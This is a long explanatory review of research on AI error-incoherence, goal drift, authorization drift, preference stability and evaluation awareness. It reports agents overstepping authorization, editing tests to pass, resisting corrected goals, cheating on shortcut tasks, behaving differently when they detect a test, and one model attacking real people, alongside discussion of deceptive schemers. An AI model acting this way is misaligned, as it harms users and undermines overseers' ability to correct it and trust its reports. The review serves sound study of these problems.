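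Suppose a model chooses between two options and assigns the correct one a probability of 90% in one run and 50% in another. The normalized geometric mean of the two runs gives the correct option 75%. The bias is −ln 0.75 = 0.29 and the variance is 0.11, which add up to the average penalty of 0.40. Error-incoherence, the variance's share of that penalty, is 0.28. With the ordinary average, 70%, the bias and variance would not add up to the average penalty.

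A model that answers with a single letter gives every other option a probability of zero, which has no finite logarithm, so Hägele and colleagues added 10⁻¹² to each probability. This makes the Kullback–Leibler version of the score hard to compare with the squared-distance version. If a model picks the right letter in 60% of runs and the same wrong letter in the rest, its score is 0.60 with squared distances but above 0.999 with the Kullback–Leibler version, because the geometric mean puts almost all the probability on the more common answer. For Claude and the OpenAI models, the researchers mostly avoided the problem by asking the model for a probability for each option. They found similar trends with both versions.

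### What the experiments found

The experiments, run in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, with at least 30 samples per question. The tests were GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU; SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and unit tests check the result; and safety questions on topics such as self-preservation. On GPQA and MMLU, each question was run three times with each of ten different sets of example questions in the prompt. Some of the variance on these two tests therefore comes from changes in the prompt, and would remain even if sampling were not random.

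The most robust finding was that, for every model and task, error-incoherence was higher where the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers in almost every sample when asked one safety question about being disconnected, though the researchers picked this example for its high variance. Length is hard to separate from difficulty. A comparison within single questions was meant to separate them, but *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* disputes it.

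Mistakes are not always variance, since a model that always makes the same mistake has none. One commenter on LessWrong assumed they were, and thought the finding trivial because harder tasks lead to more mistakes. If every unit test had the same pass rate, error-incoherence would fall as tasks got harder. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions even though total error rose too, so on longer tasks more of the failures must have been on tests that the models sometimes passed.

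Model size had no consistent effect: among Qwen3 models, larger ones scored lower on easy questions and higher on the hardest.

Developers let users set a reasoning budget, which controls roughly how long a model may think. Larger budgets improved accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that models with larger budgets are better at catching their own errors, but they could not test this because the companies do not publish how the budgets work. They also counted how often Qwen3 wrote "Wait" in its reasoning, as a sign of backtracking, but the results were inconclusive.

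### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that looks for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The program moves downhill in steps of fixed length, and the models learned to predict each step from the current position. In the test, each model followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, so its errors could build up.

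The correct answer was the lowest point of the bowl. Larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so their error-incoherence was higher. The researchers concluded that the models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

The word "variance" is misleading in this experiment. The models always chose the most probable digit, so the same starting point always led to the same endpoint, and all the variance came from differences between starting points. If a model always stopped one inch short of the lowest point, and its starting points were spread evenly around the bowl, its endpoints would form a ring whose average is the lowest point. Its error-incoherence would then be 1, even though its error was entirely systematic. The experiment is good evidence that larger models end up centered on the target, but much weaker evidence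 that their remaining errors are random.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, which they averaged in groups of up to 32. For the large model in the table above, averaging six answers would cut the variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.20.

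The rule is exact only for squared distances. In the Kullback–Leibler version, the bias stays fixed if we average the logarithms of the probabilities, but averaging the probabilities themselves can change it. With the two runs of 90% and 50%, a large ensemble that averages probabilities would give the correct option 70% and have a bias of 0.36 instead of 0.29.

An agent that acts in the world often cannot average over repeated attempts, because actions such as sending a payment cannot be repeated and averaged. If a model has a consistent bias, averaging makes it more consistently wrong.

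### Do the same errors come back?

Several studies from 2026 found that models repeat their mistakes more often than the phrase "hot mess" suggests. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) took 20 samples per question. On many questions where the most common answer was wrong, all the wrong samples gave the same answer. This concentration was stronger in larger models and in models built for reasoning.

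A model's error-incoherence is lower when its wrong answers are concentrated on fewer options. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over three wrong options, its score is 0.60 by squared distances. If the whole 60% goes to one wrong option, the score is 0.40. The trend Shen and Yao found would therefore push larger models toward lower scores. It doesn't establish that larger models score lower overall, because the score also depends on how often the model is right, and Shen and Yao looked only at questions that the majority got wrong.

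*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared results from different people who had run the same tests. On 28% of the GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every person's results. A few of these questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key. Such questions also affect error-incoherence, because the calculation assumes a perfect key. If a model consistently gives the true answer to a mislabeled question, its answers are counted as bias.

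The clearest evidence that models repeat their errors comes from *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), in which models followed paths in an image and reported a sequence of eight colors. When two runs of GPT-5.4 both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 46.5% of the time. Across the six models, this rate ranged from 41.7% to 74.3%. Random guesses would almost never match, because there are so many possible wrong sequences.

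*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark of mortgage applications, is less convincing. It presented each question with two different sets of documents and found that models that erred on one set were 3.0 to 10.7 times more likely to err on the other (6.8 for GPT-5.5). The paper infers that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs rather than chance. But random errors can also produce a high ratio if some questions are harder than others. If a model answers a fifth of the questions by tossing a coin and errs at random on 2% of the rest, its errors on the two versions of any given question are independent, but the ratio is still 5.8. The model's error-incoherence would be 0.57, so more than half of its error would count as variance.

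*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found the opposite trend when it compared Qwen3 models' next-token probabilities with those of a larger Qwen3 model. Both parts of the squared gap shrank with model size, but the variance part shrank more slowly, so its share rose from 31% at 1.7 billion parameters to 49% at 14 billion. The two-model table shows the same pattern. However, the variance here is across the tokens a model might choose at one point in a text, so it doesn't show how much whole answers differ between runs.

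### Questions without a correct answer

Calculating the bias of a model's answers, unlike their variance, requires knowing which answer is right. This is why Hägele and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, unit tests and mathematical functions. For the safety questions, they counted an answer as correct if the dataset labels it as aligned, so "error" there means departing from that label.

The researchers also asked the safety questions without answer options. A separate model turned each final answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measured how widely the 30 embeddings were scattered around their average. With few exceptions, the scatter grew with the length of the reasoning. Without a target answer, there is no bias to compare the scatter with, so this experiment can't measure error-incoherence. Embeddings also vary with wording,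 so two replies that both accept disconnection would add to the scatter if one were a sentence long and the other a page.

### Is bias a sign of a wrong goal?

Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI systems will fail by pursuing goals that nobody intended or by behaving erratically. They treated the first kind of failure as bias and the second as variance. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper and its publicity moved between a technical definition of incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, and the ordinary one, in which an incoherent agent undermines itself. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an incoherence score close to 1 even though it hardly ever fails, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it could not pursue a harmful goal.

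One of the paper's authors agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The group revised its blog post to refer to incoherence in errors and toned down its claims about future systems.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, another co-author, defended the paper's substance. He argued that if the model in RobertM's example did pursue a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would at least differ from one run to the next, which is better than a consistent one. That follows if the test covers the behavior people are worried about, but variance in answers to physics questions is poor evidence about whether a model's goals vary.

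RobertM also argued that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a tendency to aim at something else. The smallest imitation optimizers missed the lowest point of the bowl because they could not follow the path, not because they were heading for another point. Sohl-Dickstein replied that the distinction was unclear, since a lack of ability can itself cause a tendency to behave in some way, and asked whether RobertM meant intention. The objection to the measure holds whatever the distinction is called, because a model that always answers Swansea has the same bias whether it is misinformed or trying to mislead.

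Sohl-Dickstein and RobertM also disagreed about AI systems that hide their aims. Sohl-Dickstein classed a deceptive schemer as a case of bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. RobertM had told another commenter that such a system could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as anyone was measuring it. Both can be right, since a schemer that behaves well during a test contributes no bias until it acts on its goal.

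Another commenter pointed out that it is sometimes best to act randomly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random, with equal probability. A measure that compared moves with a fixed target would count that variation as error.

Sohl-Dickstein argued for extrapolating because trends measured in small models have often continued in much larger ones, and so predict how future systems will behave better than thought experiments do. This is a good argument for quantities like training loss, which improves smoothly over a wide range of model sizes, but it is weaker here because the relationship between size and error-incoherence varies by task. Sohl-Dickstein also cited a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals and organizations by intelligence and a second group ranked them by coherence. The second group judged how well an entity's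 behavior fits a single goal, so their rankings aren't evidence about the share of error that varies between runs.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limit that matters more for safety than the dispute over terms. They split bias into the gap between a model's average behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where developers specify the objective badly, however, they expect it to dominate as the model improves, because training reduces the variance and the first gap but not the second. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing unit tests might learn to edit the tests. It would make no errors as measured by the reward, but it would fail to do what the developers wanted in the same way every time, so its error-incoherence measured against their intent would be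 zero.

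## Does a model keep the same goal through a long task?

A coding agent may begin a task by repairing the program and end it by editing the tests. Error-incoherence, which tends to be higher in longer runs, compares separate runs with each other, so it can't show when an agent changed direction within one of them. Goal stability means that an agent's later actions still serve the goal it started with. Suppose we ask an agent to find the cheapest trip to Cardiff. It could lose that goal in several ways:

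| Setting | Example |
|---|---|
| Within one task | After two hundred steps, the agent is comparing hotel gyms |
| Under pressure | Emails from a colleague praise comfortable flights, and the agent books one |
| Across separate conversations | A stored note about an earlier luxury trip leads the agent to search only business class |
| Across model versions | The developer updates the model, and the new version cares less about price |

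Goal drift means movement away from an assigned goal during a task, with or without pressure. Changes between conversations or versions need different tests.

### How to score goal drift

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language models manage a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, set the goal as either maximizing profits or minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each quarter the model received a budget and a list of stocks. The polluting stocks grew several times faster than the clean ones, so no purchase served both goals.

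The score compares the agent with itself in a baseline run, where it has the same goal but faces no competing one. Let α(t) be the money it puts into stocks that fit its goal in quarter t, and θ(t) the money it has available. Then

φ = Σ α(t) / Σ θ(t), and GD(actions) = max(0, φ_baseline − φ_test).

An agent that puts 80% of its money into clean stocks in the baseline run and 60% under pressure to earn more has a score of 0.2.

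An agent can also fail by doing nothing. In some experiments it began the scored part of the task with a portfolio full of the wrong stocks and had to sell them. If ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in those stocks,

GD(inaction) = max(0, ψ_test − ψ_baseline).

If an agent buys only clean stocks but keeps a quarter of its portfolio in polluting stocks it already held, and its baseline run ended with no polluting stocks, it scores 0 for actions and 0.25 for inaction.

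Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero in each of 20 pairs of runs before averaging the scores, so random variation can look like drift. If chance alone made the difference +0.1 in half the pairs and −0.1 in the other half, the average score would be 0.05, even though the pressure had no effect. For this kind of problem, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends a null test, in which researchers compare two samples from the same unchanged model. Here, researchers could score one set of baseline runs against another to measure how much apparent drift chance alone produces.

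### The trading experiments

Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. In one experiment, the agents traded for 30 quarters while receiving news articles and emails that favored the competing goal. For example, a pension fund might complain that environmental rules were costing retirees money. None of the messages contained an instruction to change the agent's goal.

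Every model drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to maximize profits. In the profit version, the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted more, scoring above 0.9, while the two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore emissions completely, removed nearly all of the drift.

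The high scores are hard to attribute to pressure alone, because all the baseline runs used the stronger prompt. An agent with the plain prompt might have bought some clean stocks even if nobody had emailed it.

In the harder experiment, the prompt told the agent to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then to sell its polluting stocks and minimize emissions. The agent had to check the fund's size itself. The profit phase lasted from 2 to 64 quarters. The longest version averaged about 91,000 tokens, ranging from 70,000 for GPT-4o mini to 115,000 for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

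All four models drifted more after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift through actions in 240 runs, and it kept a little of what it should have sold only in the hardest conditions. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through actions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly kept the wrong ones. Each model's 20 runs continued from a single log of the profit phase, so an unusual log could have affected all of them.

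Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, drift was much lower in most cases, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies. This suggests that agents imitate their own earlier behavior, but most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

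### Newer agents

By 2026, the original test had become too easy. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) ran it with a strengthened prompt on GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted in 30 quarters of pressure.

They scored what the agent held at each step instead of adding up everything it had bought:

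GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the assigned goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, this is just the share in the wrong stocks. An agent that goes wrong and then fully corrects itself returns to 0, whereas on the earlier score its old purchases would still count against it. The new score doesn't subtract a baseline, however, so ordinary mistakes count as drift.

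The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted:

| Test | Newer models that consistently kept or returned to the goal |
|---|---|
| 30 quarters of pressure | All |
| Taking over after 30 quarters of pressure | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini |
| Taking over after a missed switch of goals, 16-quarter first phase | GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| The same, 32-quarter first phase | GPT-5.1 |

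After the missed switch, most models recognized the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but they did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought. A misunderstanding may explain some of this, since in the takeover test under pressure, GPT-5-mini returned to the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held.

The results differed in a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged them to treat the sickest first. Under pressure alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning drifted, although neither had done so in the trading task. Agents that took over from one that had drifted under pressure were less affected than in trading, and only Qwen3-235B still strayed noticeably from its goal. The models may have recovered more easily because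 sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio.

### Keeping the goal but not its limits

An agent can pursue its goal while breaking the rules that came with it. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) wrote 648 tasks that an agent could complete within its authorization, but each had an unauthorized shortcut that looked useful. For example, an agent drafting an email might search a manager's mailbox for background.

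Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of its runs and overstepped its authorization in 57%. Llama 4 Maverick completed 27% and overstepped in 3%. Across the 13 models, those that completed more tasks generally overstepped more. This doesn't establish that capability makes models less careful, because an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to break a rule. Overstepping also did not rise steadily with size. The rate was 45% for a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, 61% for one with 35 billion and 43% for one with 397 billion. All these rates are much higher than one would expect in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only tasks in which trial agents had overstepped.

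When a task outgrows the amount of text a model can process, the software asks the model for a summary and continues from that. The summary can leave out rules the agent was given. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined these summaries in a benchmark where agents rebuild a program under three rules: they must not copy the original, use the internet or wrap existing code. The summaries kept the goal, but on average about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In logs of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

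A drift score based on the goal would miss these failures. The remedy is also different. An agent that has lost a rule needs to see it again, and making the agent more resistant to pressure will not help.

### Assigned goals and elicited preferences

The preferences that researchers elicit with forced choices don't come from a task prompt, and they may stay the same while an agent abandons its assigned goal. A *Utility Engineering* co-author wrote in a forum comment that a model's utilities were "very stable" along long logs of coding work, but gave no figures. According to the paper's appendix, Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini their preference questions after progressively longer excerpts from software-repair tasks, and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes at ten points.

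For GPT-4o mini, the fitted slopes lay between −0.06 and 0.07, on a utility scale from about −3 to 3. If these are changes per checkpoint, the steepest would add up to about 0.6 over the whole log, which is small but not negligible. Utilities with and without the coding text were highly correlated in both models, so irrelevant technical text hardly affected their stated preferences. The check did not include an argument about the outcomes or a goal that conflicted with the preferences.

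Stable preferences may even cause goal drift. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule that favored one value over another. Under one rule, the agent had to save time by reusing an earlier login check instead of repeating it for sensitive operations. When the code contained comments in favor of security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking this rule to breaking it every time by the ninth request. When the rule required the extra check and the comments favored speed, the model showed little drift.

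When comments appealed to privacy, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both abandoned a rule against anonymizing user data. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy when comments praised the value of complete data. Saebo and colleagues infer that the agents drift toward values they hold strongly. But the researchers inferred those values from the drift itself, so testing the explanation would require measuring the agents' values separately.

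### Across conversations and versions

A model that starts each conversation fresh can carry a change from one conversation to the next only through stored text. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave eight models memories of a user's personality traits, such as impatience or thrift, then assigned them tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The memories worsened the settings the models chose for their tools in 38–83% of cases, compared with 5–12% for neutral memories.

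Agents can also write such text themselves. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Hall and Nguyen (2026) ran 3,680 sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro summarized documents for a simulated manager. Agents whose adequate work was rejected five or six times without explanation became more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in, and some passed the attitude on in notes to future agents. This is compatible with utilities staying stable along coding logs, because those logs contained no grievance for the model to write about. Hall and Nguyen measured stated attitudes, which may not affect how well an agent does its next job.

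Comparing versions of a model requires knowing how much one version's answers vary. Kaplan cites a 2024 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that found large changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June 2023. Repeated answers from the same version had differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, so a difference of that size between versions would have meant little. Results can also depend on settings, such as whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small Qwen model on data that included harmful medical advice. When the model reasoned first, its answers hardly changed unless at least 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off they shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

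*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that measured values became more tightly clustered over successive GPT, Qwen and Llama models. The whole cluster can still move between versions, as it did in that study when developers trained base models to follow instructions.

### When should an agent change course?

An agent looking for the cheapest trip to Cardiff should change its plan if the airline cancels the flight, and change its goal if the user decides to go to Bangkok instead. Neither change is drift, but *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no general criterion for telling acceptable adaptation from drift.

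Arike and colleagues tried to rule out changes of strategy by making the emails argue for profits on grounds unrelated to the environment. They also included occasional messages from the fund's management, so that an agent could expect management to announce any real change of goal. This handles most cases, but in one email from the follow-up experiments, a pension trustee warns that renewing the fund's mandate depends on better returns. An agent trying to cut emissions could reasonably buy some profitable stocks to keep the fund in business.

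The coding experiment is more ambiguous. According to one of its comments, auditors had found a critical privacy violation and all user data had to be anonymized immediately. A human programmer would probably stop and ask. Yet anyone able to edit the file could have written the comment, so an agent that always obeyed such notices would be easy to manipulate. A better test would deliver the same request from someone with authority to change the goal and from someone without it, and count compliance as drift only in the second case.

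Agents often fail to change goals when they should. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), models scored 0.469 when users revised their requests during a conversation, and 0.734 when users gave the final request at the start and never changed it. Both kinds of conversation had the same number of turns, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) found a trade-off across repeated sessions. Models that adapted strongly to a user were poor at resisting drift, while models that kept closer to the facts missed legitimate changes of mind.

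A model can be perfectly stable while pursuing the wrong goal. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, replacing profits with emissions as the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning usually went on maximizing profits. Measured against the original goal, they were completely stable. In the emergency room task, a drift score of 0 meant that the model put every insured patient ahead of every uninsured one, even though critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift may also resist correction by people.

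A score that compares an agent with its own starting point can fail to detect a goal that was wrong from the start. If an agent told to cut emissions puts half its money into polluting stocks in both the baseline and the test, the formula used by Arike and colleagues gives it a drift score of 0. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that played people with assigned values in repeated conversations. Under the strict criterion, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters drifted from the values they had expressed in their first two conversations. But across all the models, the simulated population had shifted away from its assigned values, toward an emphasis on survival and security.

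## How can difficulty and comprehension be held fixed when models are compared?

A model that never understood its assigned goal can get a low drift score because it behaves the same way whether or not it is under pressure. A weak model may also choose in cycles because it confuses the options, even if it would rank them consistently once it understood them. A strong model gets most easy questions right, so its remaining errors come from hard ones, where its answers may vary more. The difference between its score and a weak model's then partly reflects which questions each model got wrong.

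### Grouping questions by difficulty

To compare models on equally hard questions, Hägele and colleagues sorted 5,700 MMLU questions into equal-sized groups by how long Qwen3 32B, the largest model they tested in that family, reasoned about them. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, and smaller Qwen3 models tended to reason longer about the same questions that Qwen3 32B did, so reasoning length is a reasonable stand-in for difficulty. But it did not match human judgments of difficulty well. On GPQA, models reasoned for about equally long in the three categories that people had labeled hardest.

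In the easy groups, error-incoherence (the share of error that comes from variance) fell as models got larger. In the hardest group it tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. The researchers found the same pattern on GPQA and in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, except that Llama 3 showed no rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

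Some of the Gemma and Llama results also reflect failures to follow the answer format. When the software could not read an answer, the researchers scored it as an equal probability for every option. A model that failed this way in every run would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0. The weakest models can therefore look the most coherent. Qwen3 did not have this problem.

Grouping holds the questions fixed, but not how hard they are for each model. Because error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail question equals the pass rate, it rises when a large model starts to pass a hard question that a small one nearly always fails. It can fall on easy questions. On a set of 100, a small model might always pass 90 and pass each of the other ten half of the time, which gives an error-incoherence of 0.5. If a large model always passes 98 and always fails two, perhaps because the answer key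 is wrong, its error-incoherence is 0. Both trends that Hägele and colleagues found could arise this way, because a model's answers vary most on questions at the edge of its ability, and a larger model has harder questions at that edge.

The choice of reference model may exaggerate the rise in the hardest group. Qwen3 32B was both the reference and one of the models compared, so that group contains the questions that were hard for that model. A reference model from another family would avoid this. Researchers could also choose question sets on which the two models being compared are equally accurate. On pass-or-fail questions, a difference in error-incoherence would then mean that one model is more consistent in which questions it fails.

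### Splitting the answers to a single question

To separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length for that question, so every question appears in both halves. Average accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the half with longer reasoning. They found the same when they split the SWE-bench runs by number of actions.

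A critic has pointed out that the questions could still be responsible. There may be plausible short arguments for only one or two of the answers, and plausible long arguments for several. Suppose a model answers the question about the capital of Wales as follows:

| Answers | Cardiff | Swansea | Newport | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.60 |
| Longer reasoning | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.70 |

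The longer answers are equally accurate but score higher because a second wrong answer can be defended at length. This could be a property of the question, in which case it would hold for any model.

Experiments in which researchers set the reasoning length are better evidence about cause, but their results conflict. Larger reasoning budgets slightly lowered error-incoherence for most of the models. But Hägele and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ghosal and colleagues, who inserted extra "Wait" tokens to prolong the reasoning and found that outputs varied more. Longer reasoning has therefore not been shown to make errors less coherent. The correlation holds despite the criticism, and it is useful even if nobody knows its cause. When a model takes much longer than usual over a question, a developer has a reason to ask it again and compare the answers.

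### Did the model understand the question?

Some apparent preferences are misunderstandings. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) offered models a prize for drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with equal numbers of red and black balls and one with an unknown mixture. Most models strongly favored the urn with the known mixture. Olmo 3 7B Instruct appeared neutral, but it was mostly choosing based on the order in which the prompt listed the urns. In another task, several models that did not reason before answering became more willing to accept a coin-flip gamble as the possible loss grew.

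The simplest control is a choice in which one option is clearly better. All twelve models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* passed such a test, so their other failures are unlikely to come from an inability to understand the options. A model that fails the test may still have understood it, though. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3 8B whether it preferred $20 or $30, it wrote in its reasoning that $30 was more, but then that an AI cannot receive money and that the user might be testing whether it recognized this. It reached "Indifferent" in its reasoning, then answered $30. Asking which amount would leave a person richer would test comprehension without raising that problem.

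A model that can correctly say $30 is more than $20 may still misunderstand a lottery with four outcomes. A better control than such a simple comparison is a question that has the same form and length as the real one but also has a definite answer. Hosseini and colleagues used this kind of control by writing answerable and unanswerable questions about the same ranking. Accuracy was much lower on the unanswerable ones, and because both kinds required reading the same ranking, poor reading cannot explain the whole gap. The gap was smallest when a model only had to detect that an item was missing, and largest when it had to infer that the ranking did not settle the question. A preference experiment could pair "Which trip do you prefer?" with "Which trip costs less in total?", using the same two descriptions. If a model answers the cost questions correctly but its preferences form cycles, misreading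 is probably not the cause.

Factual questions also provide a baseline for the effects of wording. *Brittlebench* (Romanou et al., 2026), cited by Hägele and colleagues, found that rewording questions without changing their meaning can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. If rewording changes a model's preferences no more often than it changes its factual answers, there is little reason to think the preferences are especially unstable.

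Researchers should also check that the model is choosing from the options it was given. The completeness index from the investment study can detect a model that starts explaining instead of choosing, but not one that ignores the descriptions and always answers "A". In some prompts, Tak and colleagues told the model to repeat its chosen option word for word, which makes an invented or garbled option easy to spot.

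It is less clear what to do with models that fail these checks. Keeping them mixes poor comprehension with inconsistent preferences. Dropping them usually removes the weakest models, which narrows the range of capability and makes a real trend harder to detect. The best solution is to set the threshold in advance and report the results with and without the models that fail, as Wang and colleagues did for models with strong position bias.

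### Does reasoning reduce axiom violations?

Letting a model reason can improve both its comprehension and its consistency. Andrews cites the study by Tak and colleagues as evidence that models violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms less often when they use additional reasoning tokens. Tak and colleagues compared models that reasoned with models that didn't, rather than giving one model steadily larger reasoning budgets, so their results support the claim that reasoning helps, but not that each increase helps further.

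Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a reversed preference as a violation. For transitivity, they looked for preference cycles among triples of options. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery paying $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points. A model passed if it switched to the lottery and never switched back. For independence, they mixed the same third prize into both options and checked whether the preference stayed the same. Models that reasoned satisfied the axioms more often.

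In the continuity and independence tests, however, the prompt told the model to maximize its monetary gain. A model that follows this instruction should switch to the lottery when the chance of $30 passes 50%, so the test measures whether it can calculate an expected value. In a separate experiment, when models answered without reasoning, they often chose between a gamble and a sure amount with little regard to which was worth more. With reasoning on, their choices changed sharply near the point where the two were worth the same. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better arithmetic rather than more consistent preferences.

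Comparisons that switch reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 model are the most informative because the weights stay the same. Reasoning doesn't help on every test. For example, it lowered the share of improvement ladders that GLM-4.5 Hybrid passed, so a comparison between models should include both settings where possible.

### Models that recognize a test

A capable model may also notice that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability, explains that the model might then behave better because it expects someone to check, or worse because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that test recognition increases with size in open-weight model families. If recognition also affects consistency, test results could show consistency changing with capability when it would not in ordinary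 use.

How much recognizing a test affects a model's behavior is uncertain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes one study in which the effects differed in size and direction between models, and another in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested hardly changed its answers. Kaplan cites a finding that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a result is wrong.

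Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that the problem is growing. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable a task with a tempting shortcut, and sometimes added a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
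| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, but the line doubled the gap between the two models from 23 to 46 percentage points. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a larger set of audits. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, investigators who examined the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the report gives little indication of whether those choices became better or worse.

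A model can wrongly think that a situation is just a test, so discarding every transcript in which it mentions a test would not solve the problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its cybersecurity test. When the researchers recreated the situation in a simulation, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. A model could make the same mistake in ordinary use.

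Wang and colleagues argue that a model recognizing it is being tested is less of a threat to their experiment, because the model has to do the task it chooses and it isn't obvious which choice a tester would want. This is reasonable for a choice between two writing tasks, but less convincing for questions about whether a model would accept being shut down, where a developer's preferred answer is easy to guess. A model could also recognize a test of transitivity and take care to be consistent. Researchers can test for this by adding a line like peralice's to a random half of the conversations and checking whether the difference between the models changes.

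### Measuring capability and choosing settings

Wang and colleagues replaced MMLU, on which many newer models score near the top, with a composite index. When they repeated the analysis with six other measures, 14 of their 15 correlations kept the same sign under all six, so the results probably don't depend on quirks of one index. However, the six checks aren't independent, because they used the same models and the measures largely agree (their rank correlations with the main index ranged from 0.75 to 0.97). One of the measures was the release date, so the trend could reflect newer training methods as easily as greater capability.

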